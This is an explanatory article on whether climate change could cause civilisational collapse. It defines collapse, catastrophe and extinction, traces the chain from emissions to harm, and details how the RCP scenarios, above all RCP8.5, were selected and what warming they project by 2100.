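# Climate change and civilisational collapse: what the RCP emissions scenarios project and what they show about the risk

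## What collapse, catastrophe and extinction mean, and how emissions lead to harm

Human activity, mostly burning coal, oil and gas, has warmed the Earth by about 1.4 °C since the second half of the nineteenth century, and the warming continues. Most research on the consequences deals with harms well short of the end of civilisation, such as poor harvests, deaths from heat and flooded coasts. Fewer studies examine whether warming could cause states to collapse, break up the global economy or even drive humans extinct. Some researchers think such outcomes are very unlikely, while others think they are plausible and badly neglected.

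Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people answering different questions. Someone who says climate change threatens civilisation may mean that a few poor states will fail, or that billions of people will die. They may have 2 °C of warming in mind, or 6 °C. They may think that heat and hunger would kill people, or only that warming would make nuclear war more likely. Kemp (2023) argues that the common question "Is climate change an existential threat?" is not sensible, because existing definitions of "existential" are useless for assessing catastrophic risk. The usual definition is an enduring and significant loss of humanity's long-term potential, which leaves open what that potential is.

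### Four outcomes

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued that warming could cause a global catastrophe and that scientists should study the possibility. The paper's table of terms is the closest thing the field has to a common vocabulary.

Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting and large loss of a society's political order, population or productive capacity. Kemp and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires political fragmentation or state failure together with a rapid and enduring loss of capital and of the system's identity. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* instead defines collapse as a steep fall in a society's capacity to provide things like food, housing and security. Each of these definitions can apply to a single country. Global civilisational collapse, which has no entry of its own in the table, is the collapse of most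 of the world's societies, so that no large region remains intact to help the others recover.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or severely disrupts the systems it depends on, without necessarily ending either. Kemp and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring both the loss of 25% of the world's population and severe disruption of critical global systems such as food, within years or decades. If the loss is 10%, they call it "global decimation". With roughly 8.3 billion people alive today, a 10% loss would mean about 830 million deaths. A 25% loss would mean about 2.1 billion, leaving about as many people as were alive at the turn of the century.

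Collapse and catastrophe can each happen without the other. For example, governments could fail on every continent while most people survived, or a pandemic could kill a quarter of humanity while governments stayed in office.

Human extinction means that nobody is left, so its definition needs no threshold. Kemp and colleagues distinguish extinction risk, the probability of extinction over a stated period, from an extinction threat, which is anything that contributes plausibly and significantly to that probability. Climate change could be an extinction threat without directly killing the last person, or even most people.

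Here is how three historical cases fare under the paper's stricter definitions:

| | Black Death, 1346–53 | Second World War | Somalia after 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of humanity killed | about 10% | 3–4% | far below 0.1% |
| Societal collapse | mostly no | in places, briefly | yes |
| Global decimation (10%) | borderline | no | no |
| Global catastrophe (25%) | no | no | no |

The Black Death's toll is uncertain, but *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?* (Fabiano, 2023) estimates that it killed between a quarter and two-thirds of Europeans, and about 10% of humanity. The 10% figure adds up rough regional estimates. If a third of Europeans died, that was 5.5% of the world's population at the time. The same death rate across the Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5%. Records for Asia barely exist, so Fabiano supposes that China lost people at half the European rate,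 which adds 3%. An earlier review by Luke Muehlhauser arrived at 5–15%. Wikipedia's highest death toll would imply 44%, well above the 25% threshold, but Fabiano considers it nearly impossible.

The plague therefore falls roughly at the 10% threshold. This fits Kemp and colleagues' intention that 10% mark a loss with a precedent and 25% one without, though they admit that both figures are partly arbitrary. Whether Europe collapsed depends on the definition. Its population loss was rapid, large and lasting, which meets the broad definition. But the narrower definition includes state failure, which was mostly absent, as the kingdoms of England and France kept their crowns, courts and taxes and went on fighting each other.

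The Second World War killed an estimated 70 to 85 million people, out of about 2.3 billion, and wrecked trade and food supplies across much of the world. That makes it a global catastrophe in the loose sense, although the death toll falls well short of even the 10% line. Germany's state ceased to exist in 1945, but this doesn't count as societal collapse because a collapse has to be enduring, and West German output passed its pre-war level within about a decade.

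Somalia's central government fell in 1991, and for most of the next two decades no government controlled the country. This is collapse on almost any definition. Somalia had about 7 million people, roughly 0.13% of the world's population, so even if all of them had died, the toll would have been far below a global threshold such as the death of a quarter of humanity. Evidence that warming could cause a fragile state to fail is therefore very weak evidence that it could kill people on that scale.

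The choice of threshold also affects how many past disasters count as catastrophes. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as any event that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, a threshold 250 times lower than 25%. The 1918 influenza pandemic qualifies under this definition, since it killed about 0.9% of humanity by Fabiano's figures.

Extinction is much more extreme than any of these. The closest case Fabiano found is a population bottleneck tens of thousands of years ago. It may have cut the effective population outside Africa, which counts only the people whose genes reached later generations, by 40–90%. Some geneticists dispute that the bottleneck happened, and the decline may have taken hundreds of generations.

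### The chain from emissions to harm

Every claim that emissions will lead to one of these outcomes depends on the same steps. Emissions raise the concentrations of greenhouse gases in the air, which changes the planet's energy balance and raises the temperature. Higher temperatures alter weather, seas and harvests, and societies respond, well or badly. The evidence is strong for the early steps but becomes limited towards the end.

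The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews the evidence for all of this. It assesses published literature and does no research of its own, so its reports are sparse where the literature is sparse. Kemp and colleagues point out that none of the fourteen special reports the panel had published by 2022 covered catastrophic climate change. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent measurements, updating the IPCC's main physical indicators with methods that closely follow the panel's own.

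Greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were 56.8 billion tonnes, plus or minus 5.5 billion. This total counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry made up 38.6 billion tonnes of it. Researchers estimate past emissions from energy statistics and land-use data, but the accounting is open to dispute. Government inventories for 2023 add up to 10.6 billion tonnes less than the scientists' total, mainly because governments count the extra growth of managed forests as a carbon sink. To project future emissions, researchers use integrated assessment models (IAMs), which represent the economy, energy and land use, and convert assumptions about population, growth, technology and policy into tonnes of gas per year. Better physics won't reduce the uncertainty in these projections, which is mostly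 about what people will choose to do.

Oceans, plants and soils absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and the rest builds up in the air. Air samples put the 2025 concentration at 425.6 parts per million, 15.6 more than in 2019, with an error of only 0.4. Carbon-cycle models project future concentrations, but it is uncertain whether the natural sinks will keep pace with emissions. Warming can also cause natural sources to release more greenhouse gas. Forster and colleagues cite an estimate that wetlands gave off 6 to 7 million tonnes more methane a year in the 2010s than in the previous decade, mostly because of higher temperatures. Thawing permafrost and drought in the Amazon could add to these emissions. RCP8.5, the high-end scenario behind many of the most alarming projections, is used at this stage of the chain from emissions to harm, as a trajectory of concentrations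 up to 2100.

Radiative forcing is the change since pre-industrial times in the balance between energy entering and leaving the Earth's atmosphere, measured in watts per square metre (W/m2). Physicists calculate it from the concentration of each gas and the way that gas absorbs radiation. Forster and colleagues put total human forcing in 2025 at 3.10 W/m2, with a range of 2.35 to 3.83. Most of the uncertainty comes from aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and industrial pollution, which reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Long-lived greenhouse gases add 3.58 W/m2, with an uncertainty of about 10%, while aerosols subtract between 0.40 and 1.58 W/m2. Air pollution has thus offset part of the warming, and cleaner air reduces that offset. Lower sulphur emissions have added around 0.1 W/m2 since 2020.

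The step from forcing to temperature rests on a simple balance:

N = F − λT

F is the forcing and T is the warming so far. N is the surplus of energy still flowing into the planet, nearly all of it into the oceans, and λ is the extra energy the Earth sends back to space for each degree of warming. Once the oceans have stopped warming, N is zero and T equals F/λ. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is this final value of T for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which produces a forcing of about 3.9 W/m2. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, with a "likely" range (at least a 66% chance) of 2.5 to 4 °C. A sensitivity of 3 °C makes λ about 1.3 W/m2 per °C.

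Putting in the current forcing of 3.10 and the average surplus for 2013–2025, which was 1.12, gives a warming of about 1.5 °C. This is a rough calculation, but it lands close to what thermometers show. If forcing stayed at 3.10 W/m2 for centuries, the same formula would give about 2.4 °C. (That isn't warming already locked in, since concentrations would start to fall if emissions stopped.)

Because the oceans warm slowly, researchers also use a second measure, the transient climate response. This is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year for 70 years. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.8 °C. The transient response is the better guide to warming this century, while equilibrium sensitivity matters more for the centuries after.

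Detailed projections come from Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling groups run the same scenarios so that their results can be compared. Kemp and colleagues note that in CMIP's sixth phase, a model at the 75th percentile under a medium-high scenario projected substantially more warming than a model at the 25th percentile under the highest one. Uncertainty about the climate's response can therefore outweigh a large difference in emissions. The review *Extinction of the human species* describes the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity as somewhat reassuring, because it makes the most extreme warming less likely, but adds that feedbacks such as methane from permafrost remain a large source of uncertainty.

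Researchers estimate physical impacts by combining weather and health records with specialised models of crops, floods and heat stress. These estimates are uncertain because models simulate local climate less well than the global average, and because harm depends on adaptation, such as whether a city has air conditioning during a heatwave. The global average also understates warming on land, where people live. Over 2016–2025, the land was 1.81 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, while the ocean surface was only 1.03 °C warmer.

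Most of the dispute about collapse concerns the last link, from physical harm to social response, which no standard model covers. Researchers rely instead on historical cases, statistical studies of conflict and prices, and expert judgement. The hard part is the risk cascade, a chain in which one failure, such as a harvest loss, causes others, such as export bans and unrest. Integrated assessment models leave out both these cascades and mass mortality, according to Kemp and colleagues. They also cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 had a dedicated discussion of extreme health impacts or of systemic risks like famine and conflict. Three degrees of warming might be manageable in a rich and cooperative world but disastrous in a poor and divided one, and we can't predict from physics which of these the world will be.

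### How much the world has warmed

The IPCC measures warming from the average temperature of 1850–1900, which it uses as a stand-in for pre-industrial times. Forster and colleagues note, however, that a small amount of warming had probably already happened between 1750 and 1850, and their forcing figures start from 1750.

The year 2025 was 1.39 °C warmer than that baseline, and 2016–2025 was 1.26 °C warmer on average. Single years vary because of natural swings like El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, so Forster and colleagues also estimate the warming caused by humans, which reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C per decade. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, put January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C in its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) and expected 2015–2026 to be the twelve warmest years on record.

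November 2026 was the first month more than 2 °C above the baseline. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) gives 2.05 °C, based on the ERA5 dataset, and attributes the jump to a record El Niño on top of a warming trend that has sped up. Other datasets can differ by as much as 0.1 °C, so some may show the month just below 2 °C. The world has not broken the Paris Agreement's limit of "well below 2 °C", which refers to long-term warming. The IPCC measures this as a 20-year average, which Hausfather puts at 1.4 to 1.5 °C today. Headlines such as The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) are true only of the single month.

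### Scenario, projection and forecast

Claims about 2100 depend on assumptions about emissions that people often lose track of. A scenario is a consistent "what if" with no probability attached, and a projection is what follows if the scenario holds. For example, if a driver sets off with 40 litres of petrol in a car that burns 8 litres per 100 km and never refuels, the car will stop after 500 km. Never refuelling is the scenario, and stopping after 500 km is the projection. The arithmetic is right, but the outcome is unlikely because drivers refuel. The projection becomes a forecast only if there is reason to think the scenario is likely, as there would be if the road crossed a desert with no petrol stations.

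A projection can also be wrong even when its assumptions hold. With a headwind and a loaded roof rack, the car might stop after 420 km. Similarly, emissions may follow the scenario exactly and the temperature may still be higher or lower than projected, because climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms for a given rise in CO2) differs from the model's value. So when a projection misses, it matters whether the assumption or the model was wrong.

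Extending a trend is different from all of these. Hausfather estimates that the 20-year average will reach 2 °C between 2043 and 2047. The earlier date assumes 0.34 °C of warming per decade and the later one 0.28 °C. Both rates come from recent decades, not from an emissions scenario. Hausfather says that whether the trend holds will depend on future emissions.

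## How the Representative Concentration Pathways were defined

Climate researchers have worked from shared sets of scenarios since 1990, because projections for 2100 are hard to compare unless modellers start from the same assumptions about emissions. For the IPCC's fifth assessment report, published in 2013 and 2014, they used the four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Each RCP is a trajectory of greenhouse gas concentrations and is named after its approximate radiative forcing in 2100. The researchers who picked the highest, RCP8.5, wanted a scenario from the top of the published range and didn't estimate how likely it was.

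### Why researchers replaced the SRES scenarios

The previous set of scenarios came from the IPCC's 2000 Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES). *A guide to Representative Concentration Pathways*, from the Oslo climate research centre CICERO, explains that work with SRES began with a storyline about society. In the A2 storyline, for example, the population grew fast and incomes in developing countries stayed low. Modelling teams estimated the emissions from each storyline, climate modellers projected the resulting climate, and only then could other researchers study its effects on harvests or coasts.

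*The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) gives three reasons for developing new scenarios. Climate models had improved and needed more detailed input than any earlier set of scenarios contained. Governments wanted to compare the costs and benefits of climate targets, but the SRES scenarios included no climate policy. Interest in adaptation was also growing, which required closer collaboration between disciplines.

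The old sequence of work was also slow. *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (2010), the *Nature* paper that set out the new process, says that earlier methods delayed the exchange of information between physical, biological and social scientists. If economists revised a population forecast at the start of the sequence, climate modellers had to rerun their simulations, even though the revision seldom made a detectable difference to the climate.

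The solution was to start in the middle of the chain, with researchers first agreeing on a few trajectories of concentrations. Climate modellers could then begin their simulations while economists worked out what kinds of society might produce those concentrations. Many different societies could produce the same ones. For instance, a larger population might have the same emissions as a smaller one if it got more of its energy from renewables.

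### Why the IPCC left the work to others

The IPCC had commissioned, reviewed and approved the earlier sets of scenarios. In a paper for the panel's April 2006 session (IPCC, 2006), the IPCC chair proposed a new task group to work out a "joint process" with scientists for developing the next set. Governments disagreed about whether the panel should be this involved.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *25th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-25)* (2006), a daily reporting service's account of the Mauritius session, describes the split. Germany and the Netherlands wanted the panel to coordinate the work, while the United States and Australia wanted it only to assess scenarios made by others. The United States was concerned about credibility, arguing that if the panel helped develop the scenarios, it could not keep that role separate from its job of judging them. Saudi Arabia thought the existing scenarios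 were good enough. The governments settled on something close to the American position, under which researchers would develop the scenarios and the IPCC might "catalyze" the work.

A year later the panel asked the organisers of an expert meeting to identify a few "benchmark" scenarios from the published literature. More than 130 people attended the meeting in Noordwijkerhout, the Netherlands, in September 2007. Its report, the IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions, Climate Change, Impacts*, carries a notice that the panel had not endorsed or approved its contents. Calling the RCPs "IPCC scenarios" is therefore a little misleading, although the panel's request did shape them. The panel wanted a set compatible with "the full range" of scenarios in the literature, so the set had to include a very high one.

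### How four pathways came out of 324 scenarios

Van Vuuren and colleagues report that 324 scenarios were reviewed. Of these, 147 were baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy, and 177 were stabilisation scenarios, in which policy eventually stops the rise in concentrations or forcing. Only about half covered any greenhouse gas besides carbon dioxide, and far fewer accounted for all the main components of forcing, including aerosols. Just 37 scenarios, from seven modelling teams, met the selection criteria.

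The researchers next had to decide how many forcing levels to have and where to put them. The published scenarios ran from about 2.5 W/m2 in 2100 to between 8 and 9, with a few higher still. The set therefore needed a pathway near each end and something in between, where most of the published scenarios fell. The number had to stay small because a simulation on a full climate model takes a lot of computing time. The researchers settled on four partly because an even number leaves no middle pathway that people would be tempted to treat as the best estimate.

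The designers of the pathways also wanted the forcing levels to be about 2 W/m2 apart, because natural swings in the climate can hide the difference between pathways that are too close. The actual gaps, from the lowest pathway to the highest, are 1.9, 1.5 and 2.5 W/m2.

To be a candidate for one of the four levels, a scenario had to come from a peer-reviewed publication and from a model that represented the carbon cycle and atmospheric chemistry. Its team also had to be able to deliver the data on time. Twenty scenarios qualified, but some of their teams did not confirm that they were willing to take part, which narrowed the choice further.

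Three models had a suitable scenario for the top level, and the organisers chose the one from MESSAGE, an integrated assessment model run by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. They chose it partly because MESSAGE could supply an updated version of the old A2 scenario, which would let climate modellers compare new results with earlier ones. Researchers who study impacts had also asked for a large change in climate together with a vulnerable society, meaning a big population and slow economic development. This was a sensible way to choose a stress test, and it meant that RCP8.5 deliberately combined high forcing with social conditions that would make the damage worse.

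The choice of the lowest pathway was more contentious. A Dutch team had published two low scenarios with its IMAGE model, one ending the century with a forcing of 2.9 W/m2 and the other with 2.6. Policymakers at the meeting preferred the lower one, in which carbon dioxide emissions fell to 7.6 billion tonnes a year by 2050 instead of 12.8 billion. But it relied on growing crops for energy, burning them and storing the carbon dioxide underground, and no comparable model had reproduced it. The organisers therefore asked for an expert panel to check whether the scenario was technically sound, and for at least two other models to reproduce its forcing. Meinshausen, Smith and colleagues (2011) report in *The RCP greenhouse gas concentrations and their extensions from 1765 to 2300* that the 2.6 scenario was eventually chosen. They add that it is the same pathway as RCP3-PD, a name found in older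 papers, in which PD stands for "peak and decline".

RCP8.5 had no such review, because other models had already produced similar forcing and nobody at the meeting raised technical concerns. Several models can reach 8.5 W/m2 when given suitable assumptions, but this is weak evidence that the scenario is realistic, because those assumptions may be unlikely.

These are the four pathways, with concentrations in parts per million (ppm):

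| Pathway | Radiative forcing | CO2-equivalent concentration | Shape over time | Team and model | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RCP8.5 | 8.5 W/m2 in 2100 | about 1,370 ppm in 2100 | still rising in 2100 | IIASA, Austria (MESSAGE) | high baseline |
| RCP6 | 6 W/m2 after 2100 | about 850 ppm | levels off without overshooting | National Institute for Environmental Studies, Japan (AIM) | mitigation, but close to many baselines |
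| RCP4.5 | 4.5 W/m2 after 2100 | about 650 ppm | levels off without overshooting | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, US (GCAM, formerly MiniCAM) | mitigation |
| RCP2.6 | peak of about 3 W/m2, then 2.6 in 2100 | peak of about 490 ppm | peaks before 2100, then declines | PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (IMAGE) | strong mitigation |

The CO2-equivalent concentration is the amount of carbon dioxide that would, by itself, produce the same forcing as all the gases and aerosols together. The IPCC report calculates it with a simple formula:

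C = 278 × exp(F / 5.325)

F is the forcing in W/m2, and 278 ppm is the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide. For RCP8.5, 8.5 divided by 5.325 is 1.596. The exponential of 1.596 is 4.93, which multiplied by 278 gives about 1,370 ppm. The actual concentration in RCP8.5 is well below this because methane and other gases contribute part of the forcing.

The same formula gives a sense of where the world is now. The 2025 forcing of 3.10 W/m2 corresponds to just under 500 ppm, compared with 425.6 ppm of carbon dioxide alone. RCP2.6 was meant to peak at about 3.1 W/m2 around the middle of the century, so the world seems to have reached that peak some 25 years early. (The comparison is rough. The estimate for 2025 has a wide range, and scientists have changed how they define forcing since 2011.)

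The pathways also differ in how many published scenarios resembled them. Van Vuuren and colleagues found around 40 scenarios with forcing similar to RCP8.5. RCP8.5 was unusually high even among baseline scenarios, which assumed no climate policy, and was near their 90th percentile. Most baseline scenarios had emissions of 15 to 20 billion tonnes of carbon a year by 2100 (55 to 73 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide), which is close to RCP6.

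The 90th percentile is a ranking among the scenarios that modellers chose to publish, so it should not be read as a 10% chance. The category that contains RCP4.5, for example, had 118 scenarios, largely because organisers of model comparisons had told teams to aim for that level. Publishing another hundred scenarios at 8.5 W/m2 would have moved the percentile without making the outcome any more likely.

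The organisers also decided that climate modellers who could not run all four pathways should start with RCP8.5 and the lowest pathway, followed by RCP4.5 and then RCP6. The two extremes are the most useful for learning how the climate responds to forcing, because the difference between them is easiest to distinguish from natural variation. But this order also meant that RCP8.5 would be used in more simulations than RCP6, the pathway nearest to a typical no-policy scenario.

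### From a published scenario to climate model input

The four teams had published their original scenarios in 2006 and 2007, mostly as totals for the world or for large regions. Converting them into inputs for climate models took several steps.

Each team updated its scenario by rerunning it with newer data and an improved model, but kept the basic assumptions. The teams then reviewed each other's results, which led to several rounds of revision.

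**Harmonisation.** The teams used different estimates of recent emissions, so the pathways would have differed for past years as well as future ones. Meinshausen and colleagues scaled each team's greenhouse gas emissions to match common figures for 2000 to 2005, then phased out the correction, for most gases by 2050. If they raised a team's figure for 2005 by 4%, for instance, they raised its figure for each later year by less. The changes to total greenhouse gas emissions in 2005 were small, at 2 to 4% for three of the pathways and 10% for RCP6. The common figures stop at 2005, so they leave out the rapid growth in emissions up to 2008 and the pause during the financial crisis.

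Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a climate model needs only the global amount, but soot and sulphur stay closer to their source and affect the regional climate. The teams therefore divided emissions of air pollutants among 12 sectors, such as shipping, power plants and savannah burning, and mapped them on a grid of half-degree cells, about 55 km across at the equator. Another group mapped cropland, pasture and forest in the same way and joined the projections to a reconstruction of land use that goes back to 1500.

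The four teams had used different models, or different versions of the same one, to convert emissions into atmospheric concentrations. To remove these differences, Meinshausen and colleagues calculated the concentrations of all the long-lived gases with a single simple climate model, MAGICC6, which they had set to imitate the middle of the range of more complex models. Other researchers used a full model of atmospheric chemistry for ozone and aerosols.

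The conversion from emissions to concentrations matters for later arguments about RCP8.5 because it uses a middle estimate of how well natural sinks will keep working as the world warms. If the sinks weaken more than estimated, concentrations could follow RCP8.5 with lower emissions than IIASA assumed. If they weaken less, the emissions IIASA assumed would produce lower concentrations. Evidence that emissions will stay below those of RCP8.5 is therefore strong, but not conclusive, evidence that concentrations will too.

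**Extension to 2300.** Ice sheets and deep oceans respond over centuries, so climate modellers wanted data beyond 2100. Meinshausen and colleagues extended the pathways with simple rules rather than projections of population or technology. They held concentrations steady from 2150 in the two middle pathways. In the lowest, RCP2.6, they kept emissions constant at their 2100 level, which is below zero, and this brings carbon dioxide down to 360 ppm by 2300. In RCP8.5 they let the forcing climb to 12 W/m2 and then level off, and claims about the 23rd-century climate under that pathway rest on this stylised rule. Even levelling off at 12 W/m2 requires emissions to fall between 2150 and 2250 about as fast as they do in RCP2.6 this century, and from a much higher level.

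### What the name means, and what its authors warned against

A representative concentration pathway is "representative" because it stands for a larger group of published scenarios with similar forcing and emissions. The panel had asked for "benchmark" scenarios, but the organisers dropped that word because it implied that the selected scenarios had a special status.

The name includes "concentration" because concentrations are the main product. Each RCP came from a scenario with its own population, economy and energy system, but the data that climate modellers downloaded did not include those details. The word "pathway" was used to emphasise that the change over time matters as well as the final level. Two pathways that reach the same forcing in 2100 can have different effects if one rises early and the other late.

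Van Vuuren and colleagues caution against treating the RCPs as forecasts or as bounds on future emissions, which could end up above RCP8.5 or below RCP2.6. They assign no likelihood or preference to any of the pathways. The IPCC report had already said in 2008 that none of the four was meant as a "best guess".

Different teams produced RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, using different models and different assumptions about population and economic growth, so the difference in damage between the two pathways does not measure the benefit of climate policy alone. In the RCP4.5 team's own no-policy scenario, forcing approached 7 W/m2 by 2100, which means that policy lowered forcing by about 2.5 W/m2 in that team's model. The gap between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 is 4 W/m2, so more than a third of it comes from differences between the teams' models and assumptions.

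The organisers knew about this problem. Using one model for all four pathways would have made a cleaner experiment, as the IPCC report acknowledges, but the consortium of modelling teams preferred four so that the set would reflect the range of approaches in their field. This was a reasonable trade-off for climate modellers, who mainly needed distinct levels of forcing, but it made the pathways less useful to anyone who wanted to know what policy would achieve.

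For the same reason, users cannot combine social and economic assumptions from different pathways, such as the population from one and the technology from another. The RCPs also omit any future in which the air stays dirty and aerosols continue to mask much of the warming, because all four teams assumed that countries would tighten air pollution controls as they grew richer.

### How the SSPs added the missing societies

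Researchers studying famine or state failure need to know how many people live in the affected places and how rich they are, as well as how hot it gets. The RCPs were never meant to supply the population and income figures. Under the 2007 plan, economists would write new social scenarios while the climate models were running, and researchers would combine these scenarios with the climate results by the spring of 2012. Modellers did not publish full figures for the new scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), until about 2017, and the first IPCC assessment to rely on them began to appear in 2021.

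The five SSPs are storylines of population, economy and technology up to 2100 that assume no new climate policy. SSP1 describes a shift towards sustainability, and SSP2 a continuation of past trends. In SSP3, rival countries turn inwards and poor regions develop slowly. In SSP4, inequality deepens, and in SSP5, fossil fuels power fast growth.

A name such as SSP5-8.5 combines a storyline with a level of forcing. The 5 is the storyline's number, not a ranking, so it doesn't mean that SSP5 is more extreme than SSP3. The 8.5 is the approximate forcing in 2100 in W/m2, as in the RCPs. Neither number is a temperature. Modellers add climate policy to a storyline to reach a lower forcing. SSP5-3.4, for example, begins with the same fast-growing, fossil-fuelled economy as SSP5-8.5 but cuts emissions very steeply from about 2040. Because the two scenarios share a storyline, comparing them shows the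 effect of climate policy, which comparing RCPs could not do.

Some combinations of SSP and forcing level don't work. None of the modelling teams that tried could bring SSP3 down to 2.6 W/m2, because its countries cooperate too little and its technology improves too slowly. Only SSP5 reached 8.5 W/m2 without climate policy.

SSP5-8.5 succeeded RCP8.5 and has about the same forcing in 2100, but the two are based on very different societies. The society behind RCP8.5 had 12 billion people and slow development in poor countries, while SSP5 has roughly 7 billion people by 2100, most of them rich by today's standards. The same heatwave or failed harvest would probably kill far fewer people in SSP5 than in the society behind RCP8.5.

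## How much warming RCP8.5 projected for 2100

According to the climate models the IPCC used in 2013, RCP8.5 would make the world a little over 4 °C warmer by the end of this century than in the late nineteenth century. Other quoted figures range from 3.7 °C to about 5 °C. Much of that spread comes from measuring warming in different ways, and the rest from differences between models.

### From forcing to temperature

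A doubling of carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.9 W/m2, so 8.5 W/m2 is equivalent to about 2.2 doublings:

8.5 / 3.9 ≈ 2.2

Multiplying this by the transient climate response of 1.8 °C gives a rough estimate for 2100. Multiplying it by the equilibrium climate sensitivity of 3 °C gives the eventual warming if the forcing stayed at 8.5 W/m2 for many centuries:

2.2 × 1.8 °C ≈ 3.9 °C

2.2 × 3 °C ≈ 6.5 °C

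If climate sensitivity is within the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, the eventual warming would be about 5.4 to 8.7 °C.

The estimate for 2100 is probably a little low, because the oceans would have longer to warm than the transient response assumes. The transient response describes one doubling over 70 years, and 2.2 doublings at the same growth rate take about 150 years. The simple climate model that Meinshausen and colleagues used to calculate the RCP concentrations has a sensitivity of 3 °C and gives 4.5 °C of warming in 2100. At that temperature, the energy balance from earlier, N = F − λT, gives 8.5 − 1.3 × 4.5, or about 2.7 W/m2. The planet would still be absorbing more than twice as much surplus energy as it does today, so it would keep warming after 2100 even if concentrations stopped rising that year.

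### How much of the forcing is carbon dioxide

Rearranging the earlier formula for CO2-equivalent concentration, with a slightly different constant, gives the forcing from carbon dioxide alone:

F = 5.35 × ln(C / 278)

C is now the concentration of carbon dioxide alone. Each doubling adds the same forcing because of the logarithm, so going from 556 to 1,112 ppm adds as much as going from 278 to 556. RCP8.5 reaches 936 ppm in 2100. Dividing by 278 gives 3.37, whose logarithm is 1.21, and the forcing comes to 6.5 W/m2. Carbon dioxide therefore supplies about three-quarters of the total, and everything else adds about 2 W/m2.

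The table below breaks down the forcing in 2100 for RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5. The RCP8.5 figures come from the IPCC's *Annex II Climate System Scenario Tables* (Prather, Flato and colleagues, 2013), and the SSP5-8.5 figures come from its *Annex III Tables of Historical and Projected Well-mixed Greenhouse Gas Mixing Ratios* (2021).

| Forcing in 2100 (W/m2) | RCP8.5 | SSP5-8.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
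| Carbon dioxide | 6.5 (at 936 ppm) | 8.4 (at 1,135 ppm) |
| Methane | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Nitrous oxide | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Refrigerants and other halogenated gases | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Ozone | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Aerosols | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Sum | about 8.8 | 10.0 |

Methane contributes more to the warming in RCP8.5 than its row in the table shows, because it also helps form ozone near the ground. Its concentration more than doubles between 2005 and 2100, from 1,754 to 3,751 parts per billion. In SSP5-8.5 it reaches only 2,415, and carbon dioxide causes more of the warming.

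Neither column adds up to exactly 8.5. The number in a scenario's name is nominal, and the calculated forcing depends on the method. Prather and colleagues list two totals for RCP8.5 in 2100, 8.0 and 8.7 W/m2. For 2090, the climate models behind the 2013 report averaged 7.1 W/m2. In 2021, the IPCC recalculated the 2090 forcing for the same scenario and got 8.5 W/m2, with a range of 7.2 to 9.6, because scientists had revised their estimates of how strongly each gas acts. The formula above gives 3.7 W/m2 for a doubling of carbon dioxide, while the current estimate is about 3.9. By the newer methods, SSP5-8.5 passes 8.5 W/m2 in the 2080s.

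### What the IPCC projected in 2013

Modelling groups ran the four RCPs on full climate models, using 39 models for RCP8.5. The IPCC's 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* reports the results as averages for 2081–2100 relative to 1986–2005, when the world was already 0.61 °C warmer than in 1850–1900. The third column below adds that 0.61 °C to the average, and the brackets contain the IPCC's "likely" ranges.

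| Pathway | Warming above 1986–2005 | Warming above 1850–1900 | Sea level rise above 1986–2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RCP2.6 | 1.0 °C (0.3–1.7) | 1.6 °C | 0.40 m (0.26–0.55) |
| RCP4.5 | 1.8 °C (1.1–2.6) | 2.4 °C | 0.47 m (0.32–0.63) |
| RCP6 | 2.2 °C (1.4–3.1) | 2.8 °C | 0.48 m (0.33–0.63) |
| RCP8.5 | 3.7 °C (2.6–4.8) | 4.3 °C | 0.63 m (0.45–0.82) |

About 90% of the models projected warming of between 2.6 and 4.8 °C for RCP8.5. The IPCC called this range only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, because models can share the same errors, so agreement among them overstates how much is known. If the remaining probability is split evenly above and below the range, the chance that warming under RCP8.5 exceeds 4.8 °C could be up to one in six. The IPCC also judged that RCP8.5 was about as likely as not to take the world more than 4 °C above the 1850–1900 average.

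The ranges also leave out uncertainty about how much carbon dioxide forests and oceans will absorb. Most of the models ran with concentrations set in advance, so they had 936 ppm of carbon dioxide in 2100 regardless of how much their forests and oceans absorbed. The emissions needed to reach that concentration differed between models. Across 15 models, they ranged from 5,185 to 7,005 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2012 and 2100.

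The choice of pathway makes less difference to warming up to the middle of the century than by 2100. For 2046–2065, the average projected warming above 1986–2005 was 2.0 °C in RCP8.5 and 1.0 °C in RCP2.6. RCP6 was slightly cooler than RCP4.5 (1.3 °C against 1.4 °C) because its carbon dioxide rises more slowly at first and overtakes that of RCP4.5 later.

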